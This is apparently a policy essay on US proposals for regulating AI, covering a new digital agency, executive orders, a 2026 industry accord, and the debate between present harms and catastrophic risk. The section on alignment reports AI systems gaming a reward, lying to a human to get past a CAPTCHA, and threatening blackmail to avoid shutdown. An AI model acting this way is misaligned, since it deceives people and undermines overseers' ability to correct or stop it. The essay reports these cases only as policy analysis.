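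Industry bodies work best when one member's failure hurts the others. Blackouts spread across the grid, and a dishonest broker scares customers away from honest ones. But a lender that wrongly rejects applicants doesn't harm its competitors, and may even send them business.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Main powers | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engler's existing agencies | The regulator for each field | Subpoenas, binding rules, lawsuits | Algorithms for credit, jobs, housing and similar decisions |
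| Wheeler's digital agency | A mixed group drafts; the agency edits and approves | Enforceable codes, penalties, guaranteed access to bottlenecks | Dominant platforms at first; later all AI providers |
| MacCarthy's 2023 regulator | The regulator | Rules on competition, privacy and transparency | Search, social media, online commerce, apps and advertising |
| Industry body | The industry, with federal approval | Inspections, fines, expulsion | Members of one industry |

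### One loan application, two regulators

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers banks, but according to Engler, it technically excludes vendors of algorithmic credit scores. If a software company sells a bank a scoring model that rejects too many creditworthy Black applicants, the company may not be liable under the act.

Under Engler's plan, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) would subpoena the vendor's data, code and model and compare the model's errors across groups. It would do the same with other vendors, then propose a rule for all credit-scoring models. Lending would easily meet the three tests. The rule might require vendors to tell applicants that a model had scored them, let them correct wrong data, and keep racial disparities below a limit. If a vendor broke the rule, the bureau could seek penalties and compensation for applicants.

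This could take a long time. Engler cites a federal review that found 16 rules took four years on average. The bureau has also lost funding since he wrote. He suggests that Congress could speed up the process by listing categories of algorithm that agencies must regulate.

The agency Wheeler proposes would identify loan screening as a problem, set a deadline and publish its own evidence and possible remedies. Lenders, software companies, civil rights groups and officials would then draft a code, perhaps requiring a test for racial disparities before each sale. The agency would approve the code or edit it line by line, then enforce the final code. An advisory group would track loan denials afterward and report new problems, which would restart the process. The deadline might save time, but a company that disliked the code could still challenge it in court.

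It's less clear that Wheeler's agency would take the case. Under the 2020 paper, the agency would concentrate on dominant companies and avoid duplicating other regulators, so a midsize vendor might fall outside its reach. By 2024 he wanted obligations for all AI providers, which would cover the vendor but overlap with the CFPB. Engler's plan suits lending better, because the bureau already knows the business and can follow a decision from the software to the loan officer. Wheeler's agency would be more useful if the vendor had built its product on a large company's model and that company cut off access to favor its own product.

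### The objections

Spiwak's most serious objection is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. Established companies would get seats on the Code Council, but competitors that don't exist yet could not. Requiring commissioners to have digital experience would also encourage people to move back and forth between the agency and the industry. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Does Big Tech Need its Own Regulator?*, Neil Chilson, a former FTC official, recalled that the FTC rarely met with companies unless it was suing them. He contrasted this with a specialized regulator like the FCC.

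Wheeler and his coauthors reply that the agency could overrule a weak code. That helps only if the commissioners remain independent. Wheeler's own history of broadcast licenses describes an industry wearing down the FCC, so he needs a better account of why the new agency would resist industry pressure. MacCarthy would also insulate his regulator from political control, but that protection looks fragile after President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

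Critics also call a new agency unnecessary. Spiwak thinks the FTC could supervise the same codes under its existing powers, and R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* disputes that the country lacks regulatory capacity. Public Knowledge's *Digital Regulator Proposal Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) counters that the FTC lacks specialized experience and that building a new agency would probably cost less than retraining old ones. Wheeler replies in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* (2023) that separate agencies acting sector by sector don't amount to a national policy. He is right that gaps would remain, but Engler's plan fills some of them without waiting for a new institution.

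The burden on small companies depends on details that neither proposal fully specifies. Wheeler would focus on companies of "systemic" importance, but Spiwak notes that the agency would decide which ones qualify. Engler's threshold is based on the total number of people affected by a category of algorithm, regardless of who sells it. A start-up that invents a new kind of algorithm would therefore be exempt at first, but one that enters credit scoring would face the full rules from its first sale.

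### Europe

Brookings authors also tried to bring American and European rules closer together. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, which Brookings runs with the Brussels think tank CEPS, began in 2020 as a series of talks among officials and experts from seven jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union. Engler took part. In 2022 he criticized a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have placed legal duties on people who release general-purpose models as open source, meaning free for others to use and modify. He argued that these duties would discourage open development and leave the field to large companies. The final law of 2024 exempts open-source models from some duties unless they pose systemic risk. Many developers and companies had asked for similar relief, so the exemption can't be credited to him.

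### What Washington did

Wheeler's proposed agency came closest to legislation. In May 2022 Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill to create a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission. The bill included an 18-member "Code Council," according to LexBlog's *Sen. Bennet Introduces Digital Platform Commission Act* (2022). The 2020 paper had proposed much the same body under the same name. Wheeler, Verveer and MacCarthy endorsed the bill in the announcement, Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022).

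This is the best-documented link between these proposals and a bill, although the announcement doesn't say that Bennet took the idea from the paper. Brookings would share any credit with Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which published the paper, since Wheeler was a fellow at both. Critics objected to the bill's reach. RealClearPolicy's *Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be Big Mistake* (2022) warned that fines of up to 15 percent of global revenue would hamper innovation.

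Bennet and Senator Peter Welch reintroduced the bill in May 2023. The new version explicitly covered AI-generated content and would have required some platforms to conduct audits and publish risk assessments, according to Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023). This version didn't become law either.

That fall, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held closed forums on AI with company leaders, researchers and advocates. Bennet, Welch and colleagues (2024) wrote to him afterward to ask for a new federal agency. The roadmap that Schumer and three other senators published in May 2024 called for $32 billion a year in AI research spending, but it left regulation largely to Senate committees and proposed no new regulator.

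President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on existing agencies, as Engler preferred, but couldn't give them the new powers he wanted. It encouraged the CFPB, for instance, to have lenders check their underwriting models for bias. It also required developers of the largest models to report safety tests. Brookings' *How to systemically think about AI regulation* called the order a "shotgun approach" that still needed support from Congress. Wheeler thought it showed that government could require safety testing without licenses. Beier and MacCarthy later criticized it for using computing power as a stand-in for risk. The R Street Institute objected in congressional testimony that the order stretched a 1950s law on defense production to restrain an industry. Trump was able to revoke the order without Congress on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

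President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked advisers to draft federal legislation that would preempt, or override, them. Turner Lee had asked Congress in September to leave room for state protections. Three days before the order, she and Wheeler spoke on a panel about concentration in AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reported Wheeler's warning that three companies control two-thirds of AI computing power.

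The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. In a reply published by Brookings eleven days later, Wheeler and Baer dismissed it as a series of "Congress should" statements that named harms without addressing the companies behind them. They called for an agency that would hold those companies accountable for their decisions and make them give others fair access to their models and computing.

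In July, after the June 2026 order on access to frontier models, Beier and MacCarthy proposed that federal law override state law only on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They would leave consumer protection, privacy and injury lawsuits to the states for now. This division is reasonable because a state can't do much about a pathogen that crosses its border but can protect its residents from an unfair lender. Before their article appeared, Illinois had already required annual outside audits of large AI models, which is the closest any government has come to their plan.

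## Present harms or catastrophic risk: how the authors' views divide

Mark MacCarthy thought policymakers should put most of their effort into AI problems other than existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A year later, he and David Beier proposed licenses for frontier models. In an older dispute between people who worry most about existential risk and people who want officials to deal first with harms already occurring, such as discrimination and surveillance, MacCarthy's earlier view put him in the second group. Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* adds to these harms the often miserable working conditions of people who prepare data for AI systems.

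Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk require the same few experts. An agency engineer who spends a month testing credit-scoring models can't spend that month finding out whether a frontier model helps people carry out cyberattacks.

Most of the center's own work on AI, including the AI Equity Lab's, is about present harms. In Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo's AI encyclical* (June 2026), Turner Lee called AI "a very extractive technology" and warned that people who aren't in the kitchen end up on the menu. Her concern there was who holds power over AI now, but that doesn't mean she dismisses catastrophic risk.

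### MacCarthy's case for waiting

In Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025), MacCarthy accepted that the risk was real. But he thought AI companies were not close to building anything that could threaten humanity, so he argued that officials and researchers should spend most of their limited resources on more urgent problems.

He began with the industry's expectation that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) would arrive by about 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI researcher, had set out the standard argument for this in 2024. Models improve as developers add training data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Algorithms also become more efficient, and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning bring out abilities that models already have. If this growth is exponential,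 it can look unimpressive for years and then become enormous, like grains of rice that double on each square of a chessboard.

MacCarthy replied that exponential growth in a finite system has to stop, and he thought it already had. Larger training runs were giving diminishing returns. Companies had turned to giving models more computing time while they answer, but he thought those gains were smaller and limited to science, math, logic and coding, where the right answers are clear. His main example was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which began as the GPT-5 project but was only a modest improvement. It made up answers about 37 percent of the time, compared with nearly 60 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. That drop is weak evidence of stagnation, although he added that OpenAI's latest reasoning models made up answers more often than their predecessors.

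He then cited a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, on a survey of 475 AI researchers. Of these, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, memory and continual learning, among other things.

The skeptics he cited disagree about what is missing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants to bring back systems that reason with symbols. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI had to learn about the world directly, not only through language. (The article notes that Meta donates to Brookings, but LeCun had published this view two years earlier.) The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that general intelligence requires the ability to feel, which language models lack. Her point matters little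 for safety, because a system that feels nothing can still do great damage.

The last step concerned superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every field. The usual route to it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps design a better AI, which then helps design the next one. *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, relied on agents becoming "great at helping with AI research" by the end of 2025. MacCarthy saw "not a shred of evidence" that agents at the time were close to matching even an ordinary technician at such research. He concluded that there was plenty of time and repeated a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that worrying about existential risk is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

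### What he conceded about alignment

MacCarthy regards AI models as tools with no purposes of their own, but he doesn't think that makes them safe. Developers can describe a task badly, and the system may then do what they said instead of what they wanted. This is part of the alignment problem, which he calls a major unsolved problem in AI research.

He gave three examples. Developers trained an agent to collect points in a racing video game, and it learned to circle endlessly for points without finishing the race. Researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to get past a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated programs. GPT-4 pretended to be a human with impaired vision, although nobody had told it to lie. Anthropic reported that one of its models sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it finished its tasks.

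MacCarthy thought such failures were limited in scope because today's systems are narrow, unlike a superintelligent system. He cited a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips takes resources from everything else, realizes that people will try to stop it, and fights them to protect its goal. He also cited Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who warns that a capable system would form its own subgoals and that survival would be the most dangerous of them.

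These examples are hard to reconcile with MacCarthy's claim that models do what people tell them to do. He concluded from them that building generally intelligent systems "seems to be extremely risky" until there is some progress on alignment. He wanted research on the misalignment of current models to continue, partly because it might help with later ones. In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. MacCarthy disagreed with them mostly about timing.

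### How the premises hold up

The claim that companies were not close to building anything threatening is harder to defend now. Within a year of MacCarthy's article, fears about cyberattacks had pushed the Trump administration to improvise regulation of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. Although this doesn't show that general intelligence is near, it shows that a model can alarm a government well before reaching that level, a possibility MacCarthy left out by focusing on general intelligence.

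His evidence for a slowdown was thin even in 2025, since one disappointing release can't show that a trend has ended. He also cited an Apple paper in which reasoning models failed completely on complicated versions of puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, but that result only shows what models could do at one moment and doesn't measure how fast they were improving.

The survey records what researchers thought about scaling up current approaches, but it is not good evidence about timing. A respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new approach to succeed within five years.

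The claim about AI research mattered most to MacCarthy's conclusion, but it described only the agents of mid-2025 and offers little reassurance. By his own account, generally intelligent models told to improve themselves would do so much faster than people can, and would soon far surpass human abilities. If he is right, the evidence he was waiting for might arrive when little time is left to solve alignment.

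His conclusion that there was "plenty of time" depended on these premises. It was also incomplete from the start, because he considered when general intelligence might arrive but not how long solving alignment would take. If alignment needs 20 years of work and general intelligence is 15 years away, waiting is a mistake even on a slow forecast.

The case for acting on present harms doesn't depend on forecasts. A biased lending model denies people loans this year, however fast frontier models improve. That is a good reason to give such harms attention, but it doesn't show that they should get most of it.

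MacCarthy's sense of urgency has changed. In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy called for swift action by Congress, arguing that many Americans don't trust AI and that only legislation can restore that trust. This reason for speed is political and compatible with his old view of the technology. Still, requiring a license for every frontier model is a big demand if the main danger is remote.

### The same debate elsewhere at Brookings

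Economic Studies held the webinar *Frontier AI Regulation* (Brookings, 2023) on September 14, 2023, two years before MacCarthy's article. It opened with a conversation between Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the economist Anton Korinek. The panel included Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement that May, and Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation.

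Thierer thought the proposed remedies for catastrophic AI risk were more dangerous than the risk itself. In Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), he wrote that some policymakers risked replacing a hypothetical existential risk from AI with a real one, authoritarian government control over computing and science. He was especially worried that open-source development would suffer. His objection applies much more to limits on computing power than to outside testing, because developers can still build a model and have it tested afterward.

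Chris Meserole left Brookings' Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative and became the first executive director of the Frontier Model Forum in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded the Forum three months earlier to develop and share frontier AI safety practices. His move shows that a senior AI specialist at Brookings thought frontier safety worth a full-time job well before MacCarthy called existential risk less than urgent. The Forum is also the kind of industry body that Tom Wheeler considers insufficient.

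### Washington improvises

In 2026 the federal government began to address dangerous AI capabilities directly, mostly because of cyberattacks. President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," on June 2, according to Coin Insider. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement.

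Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treated these interventions as licensing in practice.

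Companies disliked the uncertainty. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) described executives who had supported deregulation but now wanted formal rules, because they found the improvised ones worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Axios reported that by July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind favored outside scrutiny of frontier models before public release. Administration officials admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach couldn't last.

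### The writing of September 2026

By September, people in AI policy could hardly avoid discussing catastrophic risk. Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as TheWrap reported. Brookings published at least four pieces on the subject that month.

*Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (Brookings, 2026) is a collection of pieces by what Brookings called "scholars from across Brookings," so it doesn't necessarily represent the center's position. According to its introduction, the collection would also cover which regulatory actions are necessary, a more immediate focus than MacCarthy's, who advised keeping the problem in view for later.

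West discussed proposals for AI safety with Wheeler and William Galston on TechTank, in *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them* (Brookings, 2026). Of the three, only West clearly belongs to the center. Galston, a political theorist, is a senior fellow in Governance Studies, the wider program that includes the center. Wheeler's Brookings profile lists him as a visiting fellow in Governance Studies and doesn't mention the center. Their joint appearance doesn't show that they agree about the size of the risk.

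*Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (Brookings, 2026), a podcast from outside the center, addressed the question of priorities most directly. Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan joined Thomas Wright to consider whether fears of existential risk were overshadowing immediate threats. They also discussed the risk of runaway AI and competition with China, a common argument against slowing down.

Wheeler's position is easier to establish because he has made the same case for years. In *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024), he and Blair Levin called for enforceable safety standards that apply to every company. Without such standards, they expected a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners and the public suffers the consequences. They praised voluntary codes such as the 2020 Rome Call for AI Ethics, which Microsoft, IBM and the Vatican signed, but did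 not think such codes were enough.

Wheeler returned to the point in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), where he evaluated efforts to regulate frontier AI and argued that AI labs' decisions must serve the public interest. This argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, because a company with strong reasons to release a product early may underrate a small risk as well as a large one.

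### The "morally binding" accord

On September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with AI executives including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Some companies were already doing some of this.

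Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. It is not legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* noted, although the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

Wheeler replied in October with *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), objecting that the accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The accord's terms support his objection. A company designs the controls, an outside auditor checks whether they work, and the results go to the company's own directors. An auditor could truthfully report that every control works even if the company has no control for its most dangerous risk. Wheeler's proposed digital agency could close that gap by enforcing a standard the company didn't choose.

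There is a case for leaving more to the companies. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute argued in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (Howell, 2026) that AI leaders should look to themselves for solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. Companies do sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. But OpenAI chose when to stop, and the accord would not compel a competitor to stop too.

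### Could the same oversight serve both concerns?

People who put present harms first can name the victims and often the law that a company broke. They also worry that speculation about the future takes attention from people who need help now. Those who put catastrophe first reply that a court can compensate a rejected borrower, but nobody can undo a permanent loss of control. Robin Jia, a computer scientist who was skeptical of the accord, pointed to recent hacking incidents and told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences would grow as models improve. Such incidents can fit both categories, because an AI agent's break-in to a computer without being told to is both a present harm and a small loss of control.

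Some writers think the two sides should want the same things. A commentary in TheWrap called the debate over extinction less relevant than the question of why oversight is taking so long. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* recommended starting with existential risk because both parties were paying attention to it, then using that attention to close obvious gaps in existing law. It quoted West, who had been surprised by the bipartisan calls for tougher regulation at a Senate hearing in May 2023.

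The argument is persuasive about what oversight requires. If a law gave outside auditors access to a general-purpose model, one team could check whether it ranks identical résumés differently under men's and women's names, and another could check whether it helps people break into computer networks. Both teams would need access, technical staff and a regulator who can act on their findings. Voluntary oversight also fails in the same way for both kinds of problem. The 2019 bias impact statement let companies choose their own threshold for discrimination, much as the accord lets them choose their own safety controls.

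The rules themselves overlap much less. Amodei has proposed mandatory outside audits for models above a certain level of computing power, according to Coin Insider. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. They would not cover discrimination, and a small model that scores loan applicants would probably fall far below the threshold anyway. The timing also differs, because regulators learn most about a lending model from its decisions on real applicants, but they need to examine a model before release if it could help someone make a biological weapon. A shared regulator would therefore need a mandate that names both kinds of harm, with money set aside for each. Otherwise, the more frightening kind could easily take up most of the regulator's staff.
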